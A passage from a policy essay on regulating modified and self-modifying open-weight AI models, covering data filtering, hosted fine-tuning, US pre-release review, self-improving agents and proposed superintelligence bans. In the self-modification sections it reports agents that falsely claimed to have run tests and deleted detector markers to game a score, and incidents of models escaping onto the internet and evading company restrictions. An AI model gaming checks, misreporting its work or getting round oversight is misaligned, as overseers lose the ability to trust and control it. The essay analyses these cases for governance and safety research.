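That is about 70 hours on the gaming card in the earlier examples, or $13 of rented computing. Abliteration takes only minutes, so the extra effort would deter casual users, but not determined ones. The experiment ended at that point, so nobody knows how much more training the models could have withstood.

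Filtering held up better against accidental changes. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the older defences. Someone who trains a model on their own letters might weaken its refusals without noticing, but this will not give it the missing knowledge of virology.

### What filtering does not stop

When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Another defence, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. The researchers argue that someone with a search tool could read the passage themselves, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for their small models, but less so for a strong model that can combine the contents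 of dozens of papers.

The tests also used harmless factual questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model that gets fewer facts right is probably less useful for building a weapon, but the tests did not measure that directly.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of training data from several biological sources. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not cut in that way. The remaining half may still have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on how it is done, which developers rarely publish in detail. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on niche topics or on simple tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear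 whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Claims of tamper resistance also need independent checking. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but independent testers have found that the best last only several hundred. The paper proposes a standard set of attacks for comparing defences. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the method's own inventors. A law requiring tamper resistance would have to specify who tests it and how.

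### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

A developer can let customers fine-tune a model without releasing its weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. The developer can check who the customer is, screen the data before training, test the new model before the customer gets access, look for misuse afterwards, and shut the model down.

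OpenAI introduced data screening when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and in 2025 it began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. Anthropic took a narrower approach in 2024, offering fine-tuning of its small Claude 3 Haiku model through Amazon's cloud. Tinker, a service Thinking Machines launched in 2025, fine-tunes open models and lets customers download the result, so the company has no control over the model after training.

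Determined customers can sometimes evade screening, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, tested an AI agent as an auditor. The agent receives the customer's data and both the original and fine-tuned models, then gives the job a risk score. In tests against eight strong attacks, it could detect harmful fine-tuning before a model went into use. Access to both models helps because data that look harmless can still change how a model behaves.

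Even a good auditor would raise many false alarms, since few customers mean harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service runs 100,000 jobs a year, of which 100 are malicious, and that its auditor catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 60 malicious jobs and 999 legitimate ones. Having a person review every flagged job at $500 each would cost about $530,000, or just over $5 for each job the service ran, far below the $500 per modification in the earlier example of universal review.

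Private users also lose some privacy and control. The person in example 1 would have to send their letters to a company, which would decide which changes to allow.

### The American review that leaves out open models

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June President Trump signed an executive order that called on major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* summarises media reports that the White House met technology companies in early August to settle the details, and that the process would apply only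 to closed models.

Reports differ slightly on what is exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes one for lower-cost open models. The framework's text could resolve this, but the White House had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

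MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta's Muse Spark to show how odd the exemption is. During testing, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that decision should exempt 1.2 from the same tests.

Defenders of the exemption say that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. This is true but a weak reply, since the company running a closed model can notice and cut off access. The gpt-oss study is a better answer because OpenAI removed the safeguards before testing, so its result did not depend on them. If anything, testing before release is more valuable for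 an open model because nobody can recall it.

A mandatory review would also need a way to block models that fail it. MacCarthy proposes banning them and enforcing the ban through hosting websites and cloud companies, which would keep the weights from most people. He accepts that American law is hard to enforce against facilities and developers abroad, and wants the United States to negotiate with China on the most dangerous models.

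### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The exemption followed a dispute about Chinese models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. The Trump administration then considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of training on American models' outputs without permission (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Some officials also suggested barring American companies from using Chinese open models.

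Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by the end of that week, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The letter acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks", as CBS News reports, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response.

In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic asked instead for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He worried, among other things, that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine or other defence would take years to develop and distribute.

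Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. But Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, and they signed the letter.

People who oppose a general ban on open models can still accept testing the most capable ones. The two positions conflict when a model fails its test, because refusing to let the developer publish it would ban that particular model.

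Export controls are a poor tool for this. They can stop an American company from sending weights abroad, but anyone in the world can download weights from a public website, so controlling exports of open weights would amount to banning their publication. That would raise the First Amendment questions discussed earlier. Export controls also wouldn't cover Chinese weights coming into the United States, so the government would need sanctions or restrictions on use for those.

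### Tests in proportion to risk

A worst-case study like OpenAI's would be out of proportion for most open models. Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $23,000 of rented computing. A million-dollar test would cost more than 40 times as much as training that model.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with the cheapest test that could rule out a danger. They apply the EU's proportionality test to evaluations, so a regulator should not demand an expensive evaluation if a cheaper one is as informative. Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The first test shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and testing can stop. Success proves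 little because the task is so easy, but it justifies a more realistic test with a wider range of tasks, and then perhaps a larger and more expensive one.

Under this approach, a small open model might need only an afternoon of testing, while a model like Kimi K3 would go through every stage. For open models, the tester should remove the refusals before the first stage, since a refusal can be mistaken for an inability to do the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise recommends giving auditors full access to open models, because auditors who can only send questions and read answers cannot measure the risk from modification.

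OpenAI's study is a poor guide to what developers do voluntarily, because few do anything similar. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open models and reviews 37 open model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

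*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tying release to test results. Developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an incentive instead. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, and they would get it if they committed to publishing capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The second proposal is more attractive for private modifiers because it would give them more models to work with.

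### Effects on the five examples

| Example | Worst-case testing before release | Filtering the training data | Fine-tuning only on the developer's servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | No effect on the modifier | Little or no effect | Possible, but the company receives the letters |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | Shows in advance what the copy could do | The refusals go, but missing knowledge stays missing | Not possible without the weights |
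| 3. Safeguards removed, published | As in example 2; a bad result could stop the original release | As in example 2, for everyone who downloads the copy | Not possible without the weights |
| 4. Image generator, published | Could show how easily adapters produce illegal images | Can make such images harder to produce | The developer can refuse the job, and there are no weights to publish |
| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | Useful only if the tests include agents | The agent may look up what the model lacks | The developer can screen every training job |

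Testing and filtering reduce the danger in example 3 without interfering with the person in example 1. None of the size thresholds in the earlier sections does both. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers gives the strongest control but ends most private modification.

### Costs, and models already released

Developers who are held responsible for what strangers do with their models have a reason to forbid too much. A filter that removes dual-use biology also makes a model less useful to a hospital laboratory, and training that resists fine-tuning may resist harmless fine-tuning too. Research on emergent misalignment would become harder because it depends on deliberately making models worse. The developer would make these choices for everyone and would have little reason to consider a hobbyist who pays nothing.

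Licences are the easiest way for a developer to limit changes, and some are becoming stricter. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. Alibaba lets people use its 27-billion-parameter Qwen model freely but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT. But licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military work that their licence prohibited.

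National borders also limit developers' duties. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American rule that bound only American companies would not cover Qwen, the most common starting point for modification. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market. This would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but it would not stop an individual from downloading weights from a foreign website.

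Duties on developers cannot change models that are already public. Private users will still have gpt-oss, Qwen3.8-27B and thousands of abliterated models, whatever a legislature requires of future releases. New duties would matter more as better models replaced these, but people who disliked the restrictions could keep using and improving the old ones.

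## Self-modifying agents on private computers, and proposals to ban self-improvement

Testing a model before release works best if people use the model that the developer tested. A self-modifying agent keeps changing after the last person has checked it, so it may no longer match what the developer tested. Private users can now run agents that change their own saved notes and tools, code or weights, and the costs of these changes differ widely.

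### Agents that save notes and tools

The simplest method is to let a model write notes for its own later use. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave models a file that they could rewrite after each problem and that became part of the prompt for the next one. One test was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without the file. With the file, it wrote and saved a short program that searches for the answer, kept reusing it, and solved 99%.

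The weights did not change, and the main extra requirement was longer prompts. The gain was unusually large because one program solves every puzzle of this kind, which is not true of most work.

OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became popular in early 2026, brought this method to home computers. It keeps its memory and instructions in plain text files and can write new "skills" for itself.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

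Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the program around a model and leaves the model alone. It started as a basic coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
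2. Have that agent study a task it failed, propose an improvement and edit its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming problems from real software projects.
4. Add the new version to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The share of problems solved by the best agent rose from 20% to 50%. Useful changes included editing particular lines instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts before choosing one. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees, far more than most hobbyists would spend. It used no training compute, so rules based on training-compute thresholds would not cover it.

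Autoresearch, a cheaper tool, is closer to example 5, the agent that edits its own code and retrains a small model overnight. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released it in March 2026. An agent edits one file of a small language model's training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if it improves the model's predictions of unseen text. The agent can run about 100 experiments a night on one graphics processor.

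Karpathy reported that about 700 experiments over two days produced some 20 useful changes. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy used data-centre chips, but other people soon adapted the tool to gaming cards. The agent improves another model's training code, not its own, so it does only half of what the agent in example 5 does.

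### Models that retrain themselves

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model produce its own training data. In their method, SEAL, the model writes notes on a passage of text, and the software fine-tunes an adapter on those notes. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage. During a practice phase, the model writes several sets of notes for each passage, and further training teaches it to write notes more like those that led to the best answers.

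The researchers used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| Its own notes, before practice | 39.7% |
| Notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Its own notes, after two rounds of practice | 47.0% |

The two rounds of practice each took about six hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 in total to rent. Afterwards, the small model wrote training notes about as useful as those of a much larger one. But as it learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. An agent that retrains itself every night could lose older training in the same way, including the training behind its safeguards.

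### Safety lost during self-modification

Some agents produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine also falsely reported that they had run software tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this and measured progress with a detector that relied on markers in the agents' records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. Someone who checked only the score would have missed this, but the researchers discovered it because they had kept every version of the code and could trace where the change came from.

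*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study so far. It covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps).

In the paper's most striking result, a coding agent based on a large Qwen model at first refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After it had collected memories of its own past coding work, it refused only 54.4%, even though its weights had not changed. This was probably because nearly all the memories were examples of completing a task, which encourages compliance much as fine-tuning on harmless instructions does. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references partly restored its refusal rate.

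An automatic search for a better workflow similarly lowered another Qwen model's refusal rate from 46.3% to 6.3%. Agents that created tools for one task and reused them for another behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the tests on average. For example, a tool that shares a poster through a public link would expose a confidential report if the agent reused it for that.

Tools made by strangers are a more ordinary danger. In February 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on the main website for sharing OpenClaw skills and found 341 malicious ones. An agent that looks for new skills by itself could install a malicious one without its owner seeing it.

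In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), researchers trained two open models with 8 billion parameters to follow rules, then let them learn from repeated tasks in which breaking the rules earned more reward. The models followed the rules less and less as the rounds went on. The researchers designed these tasks to reward violations, so the result does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary home project. But a private user who tells an agent to maximise one score could easily create such a task by accident.

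*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues more generally that a group of agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and stay as safe as it was at the start. Without outside information, the agents cannot notice and correct some kinds of drift. The mathematics depends on a simplified definition of safety, and real home agents are rarely isolated. Still, the argument is a good reason to keep the safety check outside the system that is changing.

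None of these studies measured harm to anyone, and most used models from 2025. They also compared evolved agents with their earlier versions, not with what a malicious person could build on purpose. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can use abliteration, which is quicker and more reliable than self-modification. Self-modification adds danger mainly because an agent can stop refusing when its user never wanted that.

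### One review and many changes

A review before use tells an authority about the version it reviewed. Suppose that each change an agent keeps has a probability p of damaging a safeguard, that the changes are independent, and that nothing repairs the damage. The chance of at least one damaging change among n changes is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each change an agent keeps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, and that the agent keeps ten changes a night. The chance that at least one change has caused damage is 1% after one night, 26% after 30 nights and 97% after a year. A reviewer who correctly judged the first version safe would probably be wrong about the version running a year later.

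Repeating the full review after every change would be far too expensive. At the $500 per review assumed earlier, ten changes a night would cost $5,000, while a night's computing costs about $1.40.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes how the software may change, how the manufacturer will test each change and what could go wrong. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, the EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification similarly exempts changes planned in the first assessment.

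A single review can therefore work if someone can describe the permitted changes in advance. That is feasible for autoresearch, where the agent edits one file to improve one score, but much harder for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is designed to find changes its makers had not thought of.

### Limits that continue while the agent runs

For open-ended agents, it makes more sense to limit what they can access than to predict how they will change. The most important limit is to keep the test, the records and the permissions where the agent cannot edit them. The deleted markers showed that telling an agent not to edit a file is not enough, but an operating system can make the file read-only. Other limits can cap the agent's spending, restrict its internet access or stop it after a set number of hours unless the owner renews permission.

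The software can also run a short safety test whenever the agent keeps a change, and go back to the previous version if the test fails. Suppose the test consists of 300 harmful requests with answers of 500 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in total. Producing text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 8 billion parameters:

2 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^5) = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

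This is less than 0.2% of the computing available in one night. In practice, the test might take several minutes, because moving the weights through memory slows down text generation. An owner could still have time to run it after each of ten changes.

If the agent keeps only the changes that pass a fixed test, it will gradually select for passing that test, whether or not it stays safe in other situations. Changing the questions and hiding them from the agent would help, as would having a person read a sample of the changes each week.

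Inspecting these limits on a private computer would raise the surveillance problem discussed earlier. But developers of agent software can turn the limits on by default, and many owners will leave them on because they also protect the owner's files and bank account. If the agent runs on a closed model, the company that provides the model can also look for misuse. Neither safeguard applies when someone runs an open model and switches off the limits.

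Companies also struggle to monitor their agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A hobbyist who checks an agent's records once a week is unlikely to detect such behavior more reliably.

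### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some American lawmakers would rather ban self-improving AI than supervise it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would:

- permanently ban artificial superintelligence
- ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits
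- pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

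An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* of September 3, defined superintelligence more broadly, to include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' announcement of the bill itself, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, omits that phrase and covers only systems that exceed human abilities.

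The phrase would matter a great deal for open models. Under the earlier wording, an open model that was not superhuman could still be illegal if someone else could make it superhuman with better software or a little fine-tuning. The original developer would have to predict every easy improvement anyone might find, which OpenAI could not do even for two subjects in its worst-case study. Under the later wording, the model would count as superintelligence only once it had superhuman abilities.

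No private user is close to meeting either definition, and no model small enough to run on a home computer comes near 10^25 operations. Only the ban on precursor traits could affect private users.

### The six precursor traits

In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of them:

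- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sponsors' September 3 announcement also promised to ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, which may be the sixth.

These traits imply very different levels of danger. An AI that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous almost regardless of who uses it. But a chatbot that saves better instructions for itself is already modifying its own functions, and even a weak language model can deceive someone. A single rule for all these traits makes sense only if each one is a reliable sign of approaching superintelligence, and the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models show that self-modification is not a reliable sign.

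### Whether the agent in example 5 would be illegal

On the most natural reading, the ban would cover this agent. The agent edits its own code, so it can modify its own functions. It also retrains a model without a person choosing each step, which is a small-scale way of automating AI development. The ban covers possession, so keeping the agent at home would not exempt it, and neither would the small amount of computing it uses.

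The owner could argue that a home agent's characteristics could never "lead to" superintelligence. That would be a strong defence if a court had to examine each system separately, but the definition seems to apply to the characteristic rather than the system, and Congress would already have listed the characteristic. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a judge might conclude from this that Congress did not mean to imprison hobbyists. Writing an exception for them into the bill would be safer.

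The uncertainty matters because of the penalties. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. Someone who sets up an agent to rewrite itself knows the relevant fact, even if they have never heard of the Act.

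The ban would also cover people who modify nothing, because it depends on what a system can do. Someone could possess an illegal system by downloading a capable open model and connecting it to ordinary agent software. In examples 1 to 3, legality would depend more on the original model's abilities than on the modification. The model that drafts letters and its abliterated copy could both be illegal if the original was good enough at hacking. Britain's ban on models made to generate abuse images avoids this problem because it depends on the model's purpose.

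### Criticism in Reason and Casar's narrower ban

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The objection is weak as a general principle, since governments also ban private possession of nerve gas before anyone releases it. It is much stronger when the ability listed in the bill is common and mostly harmless.

Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems as well as pause work on their successors. That contradicts the description of the bill as a ban on a future technology, though the sponsors might welcome the result. Schlangen's complaint that the criminal penalties extend to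 reckless violations matters most for individuals, who have no lawyers to warn them.

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" against it in the new Congress, smaller than the Act he had introduced with Sanders, and said he thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he referred back to that Act.

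If the new bill copied the first precursor trait, it would still cover the agent in example 5. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement more narrowly, as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that definition, autoresearch would probably be legal because the small model it trains is not a version of the agent. SEAL would be a borderline case because the model retrains itself but a person supplies the passages. A company could also easily evade a definition that depends on human input by having an employee press a button between rounds.

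The best evidence for some kind of ban comes from large laboratories. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A home agent plays no important part in such a cycle, because it has one graphics card and can retrain only models that are far behind the frontier. A pared-down bill could focus on the laboratories by covering only systems above a minimum level of computing power or ability, although a hobbyist's discovery could still spread to the laboratories if it made training much cheaper.

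*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans another bill with a similar aim. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders bill (S. 5493) and its House version (H.R. 10538) are in committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a new version, but President Trump would probably veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". Even some AI safety campaigners have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for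 a more measured approach, according to Roll Call.

### A draft treaty that limits further training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that also wants to prevent superintelligence, chose a limit that is easier to measure. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance.

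These limits would severely restrict companies. Renting 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 at the price used earlier. By the same rough estimate, the further training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 took almost three times that much computing, so the treaty would have banned it. Training a new 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and would also be illegal. Private users would have few new models to modify, but they could keep modifying old ones.

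The agent in example 5 would be well within the limits. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP a night, it would take about 19 years to reach the reporting level and 190 years to reach the limit on further training, even if every night's compute were added together. The limit on further training is the same whatever the size of the original model, whereas the EU's one-third threshold rises with it.

The draft would enforce these limits through hardware. Anyone whose AI chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. A single gaming card is far below that threshold, so inspectors would have no reason to enter an ordinary home.

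However, the training limits do not cover agents that rewrite their own code. MIRI's researchers tried to address this with a separate article that restricts research into making AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research on training methods for consumer hardware. A hobbyist who used autoresearch to find a faster way to train models on a gaming card could break that rule while staying far below the compute limits.

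| Example | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | Depends on what the original model can do | Allowed |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | Depends on what the original model can do | Within the training limits |
| 3. Safeguards removed, published | The same as example 2 | Within the training limits |
| 4. Image generator, published | Probably not covered | Allowed |
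| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | Probably illegal, even to possess | Within the training limits; the research article could apply |

The treaty would restrict private users much less than the bill would, although MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence at least as much as the bill's sponsors do. They concentrate on the large clusters of chips that they think superintelligence would require, and accept that small systems will keep changing. That trade-off is reasonable while progress depends on large amounts of computing. If agents on ordinary computers learned to get much better performance from the same hardware, the treaty's authorities would have to lower the limits, and could eventually have to regulate gaming graphics cards too.

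## A proposal for sorting modifications by risk

The American thresholds, the EU's one-third line and MIRI's draft treaty all measure how large a change is. In 2025, Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed asking instead whether the modifier had reason to think the change made a model dangerous. They wrote for lawmakers in the EU and Britain, who they assumed would regulate original developers in any case.

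### Three options, in order

Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, with duties ranging from registration to full testing. An authority could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. But it would have to supervise a huge and varied group, and the duties would burden the smallest modifiers most. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affect it.

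Lawmakers could instead regulate original developers, who would test likely modifications, check who their customers are and leave a safety margin for improvements others will make. Developers might also have to block, or check more closely, any fine-tuning that used more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. This approach would keep the number of regulated companies small. However, many of these measures are impractical for open models, and a company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid. Developers might also ban modification altogether, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them.

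The lightest option is to pass no new regulation, clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, and publish voluntary guidance. That avoids having to predict every risk, but guidance is easy to ignore, and victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend using these options in sequence. Governments should publish guidance now and, when they regulate original developers, require those developers to plan for modifications. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether modified models were involved in any harm, and impose duties on modifiers only if enough harm continues despite the other measures.

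This order works for frequent harms such as fraud, where an authority can learn from early cases, but it works badly for catastrophes, because the first confirmed case could itself be a catastrophe. Even for common harms, the authority may never get the evidence. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modifications "surprisingly scarce", and suspect this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm.

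### The three questions

If governments do reach the last step, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding which modifiers should have duties:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier also has duties.

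The first question limits the rules to models already thought worth regulating. The second could exempt models whose developer has shown that they cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A developer would need evidence like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. For the third question, an authority could publish warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of computing power.

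Anyone with duties would have to register and describe the model, the change and its intended use. They would also have to show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had dealt with the risk by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. A company might do this by showing that the original developer's safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) still holds.

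Because the questions depend on what the modifier knew, they protect people who weaken a model by accident. But they also reward people for not testing, since someone who never tests a fine-tuned model can truthfully say they did not know it had stopped refusing harmful requests. An authority could reduce this problem by also covering damage that a short, free test would have revealed.

The third question makes it easy for original developers to shift responsibility. A cautious legal department could add a warning to every model saying that any fine-tuning may create unacceptable risk, and every hobbyist who read it would have a "reason to believe". The authority would have to ignore warnings that did not name a particular kind of change.

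### The 10% line

As one warning sign, Williams and colleagues suggest an amount of computing that could start very high, for instance at 10% of the threshold at which original developers come under regulation. They say this figure needs more research. Its effect depends on which threshold the law uses. At the prices and speeds in the earlier examples, it works out as follows:

| Threshold for original developers | 10% line | Rented computing | Time on one gaming card |
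| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 6,300 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 630 years |
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose) | 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 6.3 years |

Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this threshold does not rise with the compute used to train the original model. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the EU's indicator is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 67 times the 10% threshold for models with systemic risk. The fixed threshold makes more sense if the aim is to monitor changes to the most capable models.

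Compute thresholds would still miss important changes. The training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 took roughly 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the earlier estimate, so it would cross only the lowest of the three. But compute is only one warning sign in this proposal, and R1's improvement alone could have been enough to answer the third question.

### The five examples under the test

Models small enough to run at home usually took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A law that covered only frontier models would therefore exempt nearly all private modifiers at the test's first question. The test would have more effect if the law covered every model above 10^23 FLOP.

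| Example | Only frontier models regulated | All models above 10^23 FLOP regulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | No duties | No duties, unless the owner learns that the safeguards have weakened significantly |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | No duties for a home-sized model | Register; keeping the model offline might satisfy the rest |
| 3. Safeguards removed, published | No duties for a home-sized model | Register and show that the risk is acceptable |
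| 4. Image generator, published | Probably no duties | Depends on whether the change was meant to defeat safeguards |
| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | No duties, unless the agent itself runs on a frontier model and the owner has reason for concern | Probably none, until the owner has reason for concern |

The right-hand column distinguishes between the letters and the published model without safeguards, which no threshold based on computing or cost could do. The test applies in the same way whether or not the modifier is a private person, so a hobbyist and a bank that make the same change get the same result. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes purely personal use from the duties of deployers.

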